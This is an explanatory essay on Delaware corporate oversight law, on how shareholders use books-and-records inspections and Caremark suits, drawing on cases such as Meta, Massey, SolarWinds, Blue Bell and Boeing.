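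The two cases without serious harm, Paramount and Security First, were both about mergers, which are unusually easy to learn about early. The company has to announce the terms, and rival bidders and their advisers may have reasons to talk to reporters. When a company is cutting corners on safety, there are usually no outsiders like these. The people who know are its employees, who may lose their jobs for speaking.

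Journalists do sometimes publish early. Borden's example is LIBOR, an interest rate that banks around the world based their loans on. Articles in *The Wall Street Journal* in spring 2008 led an American regulator to start looking into how banks set the rate, four years before the manipulation became an international scandal. Borden thinks courts should make it easier to sue when reporters discover wrongdoing before a company's compliance staff do, because the company's system for detecting it has presumably failed. Courts already accept news reports in support of shareholders' requests to inspect company records, according to a review of Shapira's work published in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

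Whistleblowers could in theory provide the earliest evidence, but in the AmerisourceBergen example in the table, shareholders sued only after the company had paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fines. One of its subsidiaries had collected the surplus cancer drug left in vials, which was not meant for patients, and sold it in syringes. The subsidiary's former chief operating officer brought a lawsuit that exposed the practice. In the shareholders' later case, the judge treated his lawsuit as a red flag that the directors had ignored.

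Short-sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, have a motive to find bad news early and publish it. They will also pay for research without needing a lawsuit to recover the cost, which avoids the problem of fees. The credible-basis test does not exclude their reports, but a judge would presumably discount a report by someone betting against the company unless it included documents or other evidence that the judge could check. Short-sellers also have to expect the price to fall fairly soon, so they are more likely to investigate accounting fraud than a small yearly risk of an explosion.

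### How a scandal opened Facebook's records

In 2012 Facebook, now called Meta, agreed with the FTC to stop collecting users' personal data without their consent. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users.

The 2012 agreement made the shareholders' position much stronger. On its own, the loss of data might have been a mistake by engineers or the fault of a dishonest outsider. Because Facebook had made a binding promise about users' data, the reports were also evidence that it had broken the promise and that its directors had failed to make sure the company kept it. The Court of Chancery granted shareholders access to internal documents in May 2019. Two months later the FTC announced a fine of about $5 billion for violating the agreement.

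So the shareholders could act before the fine, but only after the scandal. The agreement had been public for about six years, but under the Seinfeld ruling, shareholders could not have obtained records just because they wondered whether Facebook was complying with it.

The lawsuit took much longer than the inspection. Shareholders accused Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and other current and former leaders of ignoring red flags about Cambridge Analytica and then using the company's money to pay the fine. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025) puts the claim at $7 billion, and DLA Piper's *Settlement reached in Meta investors suit over privacy violations* (2025) at $8 billion. Both describe the suit as the first oversight case to reach trial, although Borden had counted one earlier finding of liability, in 2006.

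The trial began on July 16, 2025. Jeffrey Zients, a former director, testified on the first day, and the two sides settled at the start of the second, before Zuckerberg had to testify. The terms were secret at first. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) reports that the Court of Chancery had approved the deal by April 2026, almost eight years after the inspection dispute began.

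The settlement was large, but it came to less than 4% of the FTC's fine, and nobody had to admit wrongdoing. Lawyers wait for cases like this one because even a small fraction of a multibillion-dollar loss can pay for years of work. A similar failure of oversight without a scandal or a fine would have given them almost nothing to settle for.

### What the studies counted

Measuring how often shareholders rely on a disaster requires data from many cases, and Cox and colleagues provide the broadest. They obtained a list of all the Section 220 cases filed in the Court of Chancery from 2004 to 2018, read the court files and found 699 involving corporations. All but eight sought books and records, sometimes together with a list of shareholders. Martin and Thomas's earlier study found only 53 cases about books and records.

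Shareholders said they were investigating mismanagement in 437 of the 699 cases. Valuing shares was the other common purpose. Where the files recorded the result, shareholders obtained records in 125 cases and failed in 57. In another 465 cases, the files recorded a dismissal but not whether the shareholder had obtained anything. Experienced Delaware lawyers told the researchers that these were generally settlements in which the company handed over some documents. The median case took just over six months.

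Cox and colleagues also found 133 lawsuits that followed the inspection cases, or 19% of the total. As a share of the cases meant to investigate wrongdoing, they give 29% in one place and nearly 40% in another, and their totals suggest about 30%. Among follow-on suits with a known outcome, 81 came after the shareholder had won the inspection. Shareholders won or settled 42 of those, lost 23 and dropped 16. That is a far better record than Borden's fourteen in 248, but it doesn't prove that inspection caused the difference, because the study had no comparison group of suits filed without an inspection. Shareholders who find nothing in the records probably don't sue, and the samples include different kinds of claims.

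The study's data include each shareholder's stated purpose, the length of the dispute and the number of pages filed, among other things, but not the event that prompted the demand. A stated purpose of "investigating mismanagement" could describe a demand served after a fatal explosion or one based on an odd sentence in an annual report.

Inspection filings fell from 57 in 2005 to 33 in 2008 and 29 in 2009, the lowest yearly total in the study. If disasters alone drove filings, one might expect a surge after the financial crisis of 2008, so the decline suggests that other things matter too. The evidence is weak, since many lawyers probably sued the banks without inspecting first, and a company can lose a great deal of money without any wrongdoing. Shapira attributes much of the long-term growth in filings to the courts, which made it harder to sue without inside information and easier to get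 that information through an inspection.

Shapira's own evidence on oversight comes from close reading of particular cases. He discusses four oversight suits that survived motions to dismiss in a little over a year, starting in June 2019. They concerned Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream, the drug company Clovis's misreporting of a cancer drug's trial results, a car-parts company's accounting failures and AmerisourceBergen's syringes. All four followed a public failure, as one would expect, because oversight suits require a loss to succeed. They are therefore weak evidence about whether an inspection also requires one.

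### Demands that leave no court record

Even if Cox and colleagues had recorded every trigger, they would have missed most of the relevant events, because a demand appears in court files only if the shareholder sues over it. Delaware lawyers told them that companies far more often produce some documents than refuse outright. Refusing is expensive, and the company may lose anyway. In court, the shareholder can present evidence of misconduct while the company has little chance to respond with its own. The documents may also show that nothing was wrong. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count these private settlements.

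A company might satisfy a pension fund by quietly giving it board minutes about a safety problem, and nobody else would know. Such cases could be common or almost unheard of, and it is unclear how counting them would affect the overall pattern. Companies might settle early safety demands because they are easy to satisfy, or refuse them because the shareholder has little evidence, and the shareholder may then give up.

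Many other demands are never written. A contingent-fee lawyer who hears about a near miss that led to no loss or investigation will probably turn the client away. If 90 out of 100 court cases followed a disaster, that could mean that judges reject the others or that hardly anyone brings them. Judges would have to change the law to fix the first problem, but a shareholder with enough money and patience could overcome the second.

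Comparing success rates would help only a little. Even if shareholders won 70% of cases both with and without a prior disaster, disasters could still make a difference to judges. Lawyers would have taken the cases without a disaster only when the other evidence was unusually good, so an ordinary early demand might do much worse. A better study would need the demand letters, including those that companies answered privately, and interviews with lawyers about the clients they declined.

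Court records are more useful for showing what is possible than what is necessary. The Paramount ruling establishes that a shareholder can win an inspection before serious harm, at least over a merger. Showing that a disaster was necessary would require finding that early demands with good evidence of wrongdoing fail because no harm has occurred. Counts of the cases that reached court cannot show this.

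## Why an oversight suit needs a legal wrong and a loss

A shareholder with evidence of wrongdoing may be able to inspect a company's records before the wrongdoing has caused any damage. An oversight suit at that point would almost certainly fail, because the shareholder has to show that the directors failed to oversee the company, that they acted in bad faith, and that their failure is linked to a loss the company suffered. Judges also expect the failure to involve a breach of the law, although they have not ruled out an exception.

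### Accidents at the Lucky Friday mine

Hecla mines silver in Idaho and Alaska. In April 2011 a rock fall more than a mile underground at its Lucky Friday mine in Idaho killed a miner, Larry Marek. In November moving rock pulled in two contractors who were building an underground storage bin, and one died. In December a rock burst, the sudden failure of overstressed rock, injured seven people. The federal mine safety regulator then made Hecla close the mine's main shaft to clear out years of built-up sand and concrete. In January 2012 Hecla cut its forecast for that year's silver production from more than 9.5 million ounces to 7 million, and two weeks later the regulator announced it had issued 59 citations and 15 orders over the rock burst.

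No shareholder sued while the accidents were happening. Within about four months of the January announcements, seven shareholders or groups filed derivative suits, all without inspecting records first. Steven and Linda South filed theirs in Delaware on March 1. Their lawyer admitted spending at most "several hours" on the complaint and reading only public documents.

The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed *South v. Baker* in September 2012. The judge, Laster, had also ruled in the Allergan case. His reasons show how hard it is to establish the first three elements from public information.

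The Souths first had to show a failure of oversight, but their own complaint described a safety committee made up of the four outside directors with the most mining experience. The committee's job included reviewing violations of safety law and management's response to them. Laster thought this looked like an effort to set up a reporting system rather than an utter failure to have one.

To show bad faith, the Souths argued that three accidents in a year were red flags the directors must have seen and ignored. But they didn't describe in their complaint what anyone had told the directors or how the directors had responded. Laster reasoned that a large company in a dangerous business could easily have three unrelated accidents in a year because of decisions made too far down in the company for the board to be involved. The regulator blamed "management" for Marek's death in its report, but used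 the word to mean the three people in charge of the mine. Only one of them, the chief executive, sat on Hecla's seven-member board.

On the third element, Laster wrote that a shareholder must plead "a sufficient connection between the corporate trauma and the board". Most derivative suits don't need a trauma, because the shareholder is challenging a decision that the board clearly made, such as a vote to raise the directors' own pay. An oversight suit often has no such decision to challenge, so the shareholder has to start with the damage and work backwards to something the directors knew or failed to do.

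It is unclear how closely the legal wrong must be connected to the loss. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (Shapira, 2025) lists causation among the questions courts have not settled. Suppose the directors of a mining company ignore repeated warnings about roof supports, and a roof then collapses during an unusually strong earthquake. A shareholder might have to prove that better supports would have held, or only that the directors' neglect made a collapse more likely.

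Laster told shareholders to inspect records before suing. The Souths could have used Section 220 to request board and safety committee minutes, which might have shown what the directors knew. Two other shareholders had served inspection demands, and Hecla had already produced documents to one of them. If the records had shown that the board was doing its job, the Souths could have dropped the matter.

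He also applied the presumption against hasty shareholders that he had proposed in the Allergan case. *South v. Baker and the Race to the Courthouse in Caremark Actions*, on the blog The Race to the Bottom, predicted that the ruling might reduce the number of suits but would not stop lawyers from racing to file them. That seems right, since the Souths' lawyer had filed quickly for fear that shareholders suing in Idaho would take control of the case.

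### Whose loss counts

The Souths wanted the directors to compensate Hecla for the closure of the mine, the fall in its share price and the cost of securities lawsuits. Laster pointed out that shareholders, not the company, bore the loss from the fall in the share price. A suit on the company's behalf cannot recover that loss.

The litigation over Massey Energy, a coal company, shows more starkly how an oversight suit treats injuries to other people. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Shareholders filed derivative suits within weeks (Bouchard, *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*). According to an earlier ruling in the same litigation (Strine, 2011), they wanted the directors and officers to reimburse Massey for its fines, for court judgments in favour of the miners' families and for the income it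 would have earned from the destroyed mine. The families had their own claims against Massey.

Massey's shareholders did fairly well in the aftermath. In January 2011 Alpha, a rival with a better safety record, agreed to buy the company at 27% above its share price on the day of the explosion. The shareholders who were suing asked the court to block the merger because Massey's board had not kept the derivative claims for existing shareholders. They argued that Alpha would get the claims without paying a fair price. Strine refused. He thought the claims were probably worth little compared with the whole company, because bad faith would be hard to prove, insurers might refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing, and even wealthy directors could not cover losses on that scale.

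The claims were strong by the usual standards. Strine had found "little doubt" that they would survive a motion to dismiss, as the Delaware Court of Chancery later recalled in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*. But the merger went ahead, and the suit was on hold for five years before the court dismissed it. According to Justia's summary of the case (2017), the court did so because shareholders who give up their shares in a merger lose the right to sue on the company's behalf. The court never decided whether Massey's directors had acted in bad faith.

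Since only the company's loss counts, an oversight suit can come before any great harm to the public. In 2008 Massey agreed to pay $20 million to settle federal allegations that it had violated its water permits 4,500 times. A company can suffer a loss like that without anyone dying. But a company that injured thousands of people with no legal claim against it could have nothing to recover from its directors.

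Lawbreaking can also be profitable. Suppose a chemical company saves $300 million by skipping legally required inspections and then pays a $50 million fine. If a judge subtracts the fine from the savings, the company is $250 million better off and its directors owe nothing. If the judge ignores the savings, the directors could owe $50 million. Shapira treats this as an open problem too.

### Suing before the damage

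In *South v. Baker*, the Delaware Court of Chancery explained that even after a disaster, it routinely pauses oversight suits while the company's losses are still developing, because nobody yet knows how much the directors might owe and the suit could make the losses worse. A shareholder who argues in court that the company broke safety law helps the injured workers and regulators making the same argument against the company.

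A claim for damages is premature if the company has not suffered a loss. For example, a plant might have a 1% chance each year of an explosion that would cost its owner $2 billion. The expected cost is $20 million a year, but the company has not lost that money. Damages of $20 million from the directors would be a windfall for the company if the plant never exploded, and would cover only 1% of the loss if it did.

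The lack of a loss also makes it harder for a shareholder to sue without first asking the board to do so. The usual reason for not asking is that the directors face liability themselves, but they are unlikely to owe damages before the company has lost anything. The shareholder would have to show that at least half of them were compromised for some other reason, such as a personal interest in keeping the plant running.

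A shareholder could instead ask the Court of Chancery for an injunction ordering the company to make the plant safe. Under the test the court applied in Massey, the shareholder would have to show that they are likely to win, that they face irreparable injury and that the balance of hardships favors them. An imminent explosion seems to qualify as irreparable injury, but the shareholder would still have to show that the directors were acting in bad faith. The shareholder would also be asking a judge to tell the directors how to run a chemical plant, which Delaware judges are very reluctant to do.

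None of the leading Delaware oversight cases, from Caremark to Teligent, produced an order to fix a failure of oversight before the company had suffered a loss, though there may be a lesser-known exception. The promises in the Caremark settlement came only after the company's losses.

The closest example in these companies' history comes from a West Virginia court. In 2007 a shareholder accused Massey's directors of failing to make the company obey safety and environmental law. As Strine recounts, the court approved a settlement in June 2008 that required Massey to set up a board committee on safety and the environment, with quarterly reports to the full board. This was nearly two years before the Upper Big Branch explosion, which the committee did not prevent. But a fire at another Massey mine had already killed two miners in 2006, and the court did not have to impose the reforms after a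 trial because Massey had agreed to them.

### Breaking the law and taking a risk

A large loss is not enough for an oversight suit if the directors merely took a bad risk. Citigroup lost heavily on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with poor credit, and its shareholders argued that the directors had ignored warnings. In *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2009), the court reasoned that the duty of oversight does not make directors personally liable for failing to predict the future or misjudging a business risk. Another law firm, Troutman (2009), reports that the only claim to survive was about a $68 million severance package for the departing chief executive.

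Gentile and Christensen (2009), lawyers at a firm that later defended directors of both SolarWinds and Teligent, read the decision as the first to recognise a duty to oversee business risk. They also thought the court had made the duty extraordinarily difficult to enforce. Shareholders have had no success with it since.

Massey's case involved a legal wrong because its management had treated obeying the law as optional. On the evidence available before trial, Strine concluded that managers thought they knew more about safety than the regulators did and accepted regular accusations of violations as normal, and that the board knew this. In 2005 the chief executive, Don Blankenship, told mine superintendents to ignore any request to do anything except "run coal", including requests to build overcasts, which help ventilate a mine. Days later he wrote that he had not meant that profits came before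 safety. In 2008 Massey pleaded guilty to a felony over the fire that had killed two miners.

Shapira calls suits of this kind business-plan claims, because the directors have approved a plan to make money by skirting regulations. A company often has to guess how a regulator will interpret an unclear rule, and a wrong guess is not bad faith, but deciding to violate a clear rule is. Directors may weigh the cost of safety measures that the law does not require, but they may not choose to break the law because obeying it is too expensive.

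SolarWinds is a harder case. The company sold software that managed its customers' computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which gave them a way into the systems of up to 18,000 customers, including parts of the federal government. The share price fell almost 40%. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted for the purposes of the ruling that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the company discovered the attack. A board committee had heard one briefing, in February 2019, and planned a second that never took place. The company used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019.

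Judge Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity was "mission critical" for a company like SolarWinds, but he dismissed the suit. SolarWinds had not broken the law. Federal regulators had issued guidance on what companies should tell investors about cyber risks, and the New York Stock Exchange had published a guide for directors, but neither set binding rules for protecting a network. Without such rules, he wrote, how much effort to put into stopping criminals is a question of business risk. He also found that the board had a minimal reporting system and that the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew of warnings so clear that failing to act on them would be bad faith. Nobody alleged, for example, that a former security manager's complaints had reached the directors.

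Glasscock noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case in which one might. He was less sure about liability for attacks by outsiders. An earlier ruling on a data breach at the hotel company Marriott had noted that Marriott was the victim of a crime and had not committed one. SC Media (2023) reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the SolarWinds dismissal in May 2023 for the reasons Glasscock gave.

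This leaves directors considerable freedom to take lawful risks with other people's safety. In the earlier example, a chemical company's directors discuss an ageing storage tank and decide to replace it in three years. If no law requires them to act sooner and the tank ruptures in the second year, killing people nearby, the company has an enormous loss and the minutes prove that the directors knew of the danger. Even so, they probably have not breached their duty of oversight, because the reporting system worked and they made a decision. If it had been illegal to keep using the tank, the same minutes would be the best evidence against them.

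The Souths argued in their brief that every mining company has to balance the cost of safety against profit, and that Hecla's board had got the balance wrong. Laster replied that the business judgment rule protects directors who try to get it right, even if they fail.

Delaware's definition of bad faith supports the same conclusion. It covers directors who deliberately act against the company's interests, intend to break the law or consciously ignore a duty they know they have. Directors who lawfully endanger the neighbours because they think it will make the company money don't obviously fit this definition.

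### Should lawful dangers count?

The main argument for keeping the line is that hindsight makes it hard for a judge to tell a reckless decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly. After the mortgage market has collapsed, for example, every warning looks obvious. Directors who feared personal ruin whenever a risk went wrong might also avoid risks that their shareholders want them to take. A statute or regulation gives the judge a firmer standard, because lawmakers have already decided how much danger is too much, and the judge asks whether the directors tried to make the company comply.

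There is also a technical argument about the charter provisions that spare directors from paying damages for carelessness. In the SolarWinds case, the Delaware Court of Chancery worried that oversight suits over business risk could weaken this protection. A shareholder could try to get around the charter by calling an ordinary complaint about careless risk management bad faith.

But the reasons for having oversight suits seem to apply to lawful dangers too. Shapira argues that directors have strong incentives to remain ignorant of decisions that put profit first, and that the threat of liability counteracts those incentives. His argument concerns legal compliance, but directors can have just as much reason to avoid hearing about a lawful danger. He also defends business-plan claims as a way to discourage short-term thinking and harm to outsiders, and an explosion harms outsiders just as much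 even if the company broke no law.

The original Caremark ruling gives this side some support. The court said a reporting system should let the board reach informed judgments about the company's "business performance" as well as its compliance with law. The hindsight argument is also much weaker against directors who made no effort to learn about a danger, because a judge would need to decide only whether they had tried to find out about it, not whether the risk was worth taking.

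It therefore seems reasonable to extend liability narrowly, to directors who consciously made no attempt to monitor a lawful danger that could destroy the company. Directors could still take the risk once they understood it. The extension might not achieve much, since the SolarWinds board met the requirement for a reporting system with very little, and other boards could presumably meet it with an annual slide presentation. It would also not cover directors who understand a grave danger and accept it. To make that decision a breach of duty, lawmakers would probably have to prohibit the risk, for example through a binding safety statute.

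### When the company itself sues

Even when a company has clearly broken the law and lost money, shareholders usually struggle to show what happened inside it. This is easier for someone who already controls the company's records, as in the case over Teligent, a drug company whose committee minutes never mentioned FDA rules.

In May 2021 Gary Buchanan, a shareholder in Teligent, filed a derivative suit accusing its directors of misleading investors about the company's problems with the FDA. That August inspectors listed 15 potential violations at the company, and six weeks later it filed for bankruptcy. The bankruptcy court appointed an administrator, who took over Buchanan's suit in 2023 and pursued it as the company's own claim.

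This gave the administrator two large advantages, as McCormick (2025) explains in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*. He did not have to explain why the board could not be trusted to sue, so his claims only had to be "reasonably conceivable" rather than meet the strict pleading standard for derivative suits. He also had all the company's files, including managers' emails, which shareholders can rarely get through Section 220.

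Some of the emails were damning. After an FDA inspection in 2016, the chief executive asked the chief scientific officer whether the slides for the next board meeting should mention it. The chief scientific officer said no and added that they needed to "be aligned on what we say". In 2019 the chief executive wanted part of a factory closed off before the FDA visited, and the factory's manager agreed that they didn't "have enough lipstick for that pig".

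McCormick let the reporting-system claim against the directors proceed, calling the facts "about as close to an utter failure as it gets". Ekiner and Felger (2025), in *Post-Bankruptcy Regulatory Compliance Claims Against Corporate Officers Stand after 'Caremark' Claim Challenge*, were not surprised, given how much the administrator knew. But that claim rested largely on the lack of any board committee for FDA compliance and of any discussion of it in the minutes, which a shareholder could have discovered through an inspection. The emails probably mattered more to the claims against the two executives, which also survived, because the emails suggested that the executives had kept problems from the board.

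The administrator was less successful with his claim that the directors had ignored red flags, which McCormick dismissed. He had the managers' emails but not the directors' communications. Managers had chosen what to tell the board, and in 2017 the chief executive had assured the directors that the latest inspection would not affect future drug approvals. McCormick thought the directors might never have understood how serious the problems were. So even complete access to a company's files may not reveal what its directors were thinking.

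The case was still going in August 2026, almost five years after Teligent went bankrupt. McCormick (2026) allowed the defendants to seek judgment without a trial only on their argument that part of the suit was filed too late, and doubted that the other issues could be resolved without a trial.

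## What Blue Bell and Boeing knew, and when shareholders found out

Even the administrator who controlled all of Teligent's files could not show what its directors had understood. Ordinary shareholders start with much less information, and what they get usually comes years after the first warnings. Three lawsuits against the directors of two companies give a rough measure of the delay. One was about Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people. The other two were about Boeing, one over two crashes that killed 346 people and the other over a panel that blew off a plane in flight. In all three cases, the shareholders inspected company records before suing. Two of the suits survived a motion to dismiss, and the third failed largely because of what the records showed.

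### Listeria at Blue Bell

Listeria is a bacterium that can survive in cold, damp parts of a food factory and kill people with weak immune systems. Blue Bell had warnings long before anyone died. Between 2009 and 2013, inspectors raised concerns about disrepair at its plants. The US Army, an important customer, complained about sanitation, and Andy Kollman, a Blue Bell manager, began testing finished products for pathogens. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reports Kollman's 2026 testimony that the company found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time stopped the tests and sold the products anyway. Study Buddy Pro's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a summary for law students, lists five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014.

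Blue Bell recalled some products in February 2015. Its directors met two days later and discussed listeria for the first time. The company later recalled everything it made, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

Jack Marchand, a shareholder, inspected the company's records and filed a derivative suit in 2017. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the board minutes for that year did not mention any of them, according to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Shareholders usually hope to find a document proving that the directors knew about a problem, but Marchand's best evidence was this omission. He used minutes full of other business to argue that the directors had never asked about listeria.

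The Court of Chancery dismissed his suit, and the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in June 2019. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, pointed out that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell replied that regulators inspected its plants and that managers briefed the board on operations. Strine thought both could happen while directors learned nothing about whether the food was safe. He considered food safety "mission critical" because Blue Bell made only ice cream.

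Marchand also had a claim against the company's executives, which required him to show that too few directors could judge them impartially. One director, W.J. Rankin, had worked at the company for decades. The Kruse family, Blue Bell's main shareholders, had helped raise more than $450,000 to name a university building after him. Pusey, a journalist at *The Texas Lawbook*, reports that the Supreme Court found these ties strong enough to doubt Rankin's impartiality.

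The 2019 ruling entitled Marchand to discovery, but the case took almost seven more years to reach trial. He died in 2022, and his estate took his place. A special committee appointed by Blue Bell investigated the claims and returned the case to the estate in 2024. The company then argued that a $60 million settlement of a related lawsuit in 2020 had resolved the claims. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025) reports that the judge, Nathan Cook, rejected this argument in December 2025, partly because Blue Bell had not raised it for more than five years.

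The trial began in late February 2026 and finished a month later. Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* (2026) calls it the first trial of oversight claims in the Court of Chancery. That is fair if one excludes the Meta trial, which settled on its second day. Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, testified that Blue Bell's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports, and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army’s Sanitation Concerns* (2026), Cook pressed the company's leaders on what they had known about the risk and when.

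Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026) describes the closing arguments on July 28. Cook asked whether a system of "loose, unwritten expectations" that let managers choose what to report could meet the Supreme Court's standard. James Yoch, a lawyer for the directors and officers, replied that the trial evidence showed food-safety information had reached the board, though perhaps not the Army's concerns. He added that even a complete failure of oversight would not make the directors liable unless they knew they were neglecting their duty.

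Cook had not ruled by mid-August, and there was no sign of a ruling by early October 2026. The estate could easily lose. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), written just after the testimony ended, described a win for the directors as highly probable, although it said the evidence about the reporting system had concerned the court. Omissions from the minutes were enough to get Marchand past a motion to dismiss, when the judges had to draw reasonable inferences in his favour, but at trial the estate has to prove what the directors knew.

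### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed and killed all 189 people on board. A second crash the following March killed another 157. In both crashes, new flight-control software pushed the nose of the plane down. The software relied on a single sensor, which had failed. Boeing had not properly explained the software to pilots or regulators.

Boeing had an early sign that the software could be dangerous. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had faced a false activation of it in a simulator in 2012. He took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

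Shareholders obtained Boeing's records and sued its directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, where Judge Morgan Zurn let their main claim go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). As at Blue Bell, the records were most useful for what they lacked. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and managers had no set procedure for bringing safety problems to the directors. The shareholders alleged that the board had concentrated on producing planes quickly, according to an article on JD Supra.

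Zurn also accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that the directors had ignored a red flag, the first crash. The shareholders alleged that the directors had relied on managers' assurances that the plane was safe and had not investigated for themselves before the second crash. This part of the claim depended on a disaster in an unusually direct way, because the directors were accused of ignoring the first crash and so failing to prevent the second.

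The two sides settled in November 2021, two months after the ruling, and the court approved the settlement the following March. Zurn later recounted the terms in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). They included a payment of $237.5 million to Boeing, a large sum for an oversight suit but only about a tenth of what Boeing had agreed to pay in January 2021 to resolve a criminal charge over the plane. The settlement also required Boeing to set up a board committee on aerospace safety, have at least three directors with relevant technical or safety experience, and stop letting one person serve as both chief executive and board chair.

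### The missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX took off from Portland, Oregon. At 15,000 feet it lost its left door plug, a panel that fills the space for an unused exit. Seven passengers and a crew member suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

Federal investigators found that four bolts were missing from the door plug. Spirit AeroSystems, a supplier that built about 70% of each 737 MAX, had delivered the fuselage to Boeing with defective rivets. Boeing workers removed the bolts to open the plug and replace the rivets, but never put the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work afterwards.

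The passengers narrowly avoided disaster, but the incident was expensive for Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 planes, capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month and identified 97 alleged violations in an audit. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken their 2021 agreement. In a new agreement in May 2025, Boeing promised a further $444.5 million to the families of people killed in the earlier crashes.

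Three public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma inspected Boeing's records and brought oversight claims in a Virginia federal court. The court dismissed the claims in December 2024 because it thought Delaware was a better place to hear them, and the funds filed again there in February 2025. They asked to use documents Boeing had produced in a related federal case. Zurn refused and limited them to what they had obtained under Section 220, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*.

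The funds devoted 95 pages of their complaint to reports the directors had received over three years, and said these contained dozens of red flags. Zurn dismissed the whole suit on August 13, 2026.

### Why the records helped the directors

The records showed that safety was on the agenda of every board meeting and that the new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The directors heard about inexperienced workers, defective parts from Spirit, debris left inside aircraft, misplaced tools and poor record-keeping. The reports usually described what managers were doing about each problem. In October 2023 the board approved a $100 million investment in Spirit to help with its finances and operations.

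The funds could not quote the problems without the responses, because Zurn could read the inspected documents in full. Boeing's lawyers supplied well over a hundred exhibits, and she used them throughout her opinion.

She rejected the alleged red flags for several reasons. Many concerned business risks, such as a shortage of skilled workers after the pandemic, and gave no sign that Boeing was breaking the law. Others described dangers unrelated to the accident. Debris left in a plane can damage it, for example, but debris did not cause the door plug to come off.

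The dispute over removal records was closer to the actual cause. Boeing had to record the removal and replacement of parts, and nobody had done so for the bolts. Prosecutors later wrote that the FAA had taken numerous formal or informal actions since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removals. The funds argued that the directors must have known, because they received annual reports in 2022 and 2023 that mentioned FAA investigations and demands for corrections. But the funds could not show that anyone had told the directors what the FAA's actions were about, so Zurn refused to treat those actions as a red flag about removals.

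The directors knew about false "stamping", in which workers certify a manufacturing step as complete when it is not. Managers reported in 2023 that the rate of violations had stayed steady since 2021, and that their efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Even so, Zurn saw no need for the board to step in, because managers were working on the problem with training and new tracking tools.

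The funds' other main argument was that the board had set production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. They compared Boeing with Massey, the coal company whose managers treated safety law as optional. Zurn thought the comparison weak. The funds did not claim that the targets themselves were illegal, and their own complaint described Boeing delaying production increases when it found defects.

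Her conclusion on stamping seems the most open to criticism. The violations could make an aircraft's safety records unreliable, and after three years without improvement a director might reasonably have asked whether more training would work. But an oversight claim requires bad faith, and it is difficult to call directors dishonest for accepting a plan that looked serious but proved inadequate. The funds had better evidence that the board responded poorly than that it didn't care.

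Boeing's earlier reforms helped its directors in the second suit. The committee that Boeing set up under the first settlement held many of the meetings that Zurn cited when she dismissed the case. Some lawyers had hoped that Boeing's history would count against its directors. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) describes the argument that a company should face stiffer liability if it promises reforms after one failure and then fails again.

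Other boards will probably learn from this. *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, calls the decision a practical roadmap and advises boards to record their discussions of risk as they happen. Shapira noticed a wave of such advice after Blue Bell and thought it would improve the flow of information inside companies. He may be right, since a manager who has to present safety data to a committee every few months will find it harder to hide a problem. But a board could also keep excellent minutes while changing very little in the factory, and a shareholder might struggle to tell this from the minutes.

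### How long shareholders waited

The table sets out the three cases. Some of the dates are ranges because the shareholders must have seen the records they used in a lawsuit by the date of the suit, but may have seen them earlier.

| Stage | Blue Bell | Boeing, 737 MAX crashes | Boeing, door plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal warning | 2011, possible listeria in products | 2012, simulator test | February 2022, report to the safety committee on debris and late repairs |
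| First public harm | Early 2015 | October 2018 | January 2024 |
| Inspection demand | Between 2015 and 2017 | Between late 2018 and mid-2021 | Between January 2024 and February 2025 |
| Production of records | By 2017 | By June 2021 | By February 2025 |
| Complaint | 2017 | 2019, later amended | February 2025 in Delaware, amended that August |
| Ruling | June 2019, suit revived | September 2021, main claim allowed | August 2026, suit dismissed |
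| Outcome | Trial held in 2026, decision pending | $237.5 million and board reforms | Nothing recovered |
| Years from first warning to shareholder access | About 4 to 6 | About 6 to 9 | About 2 to 3 |

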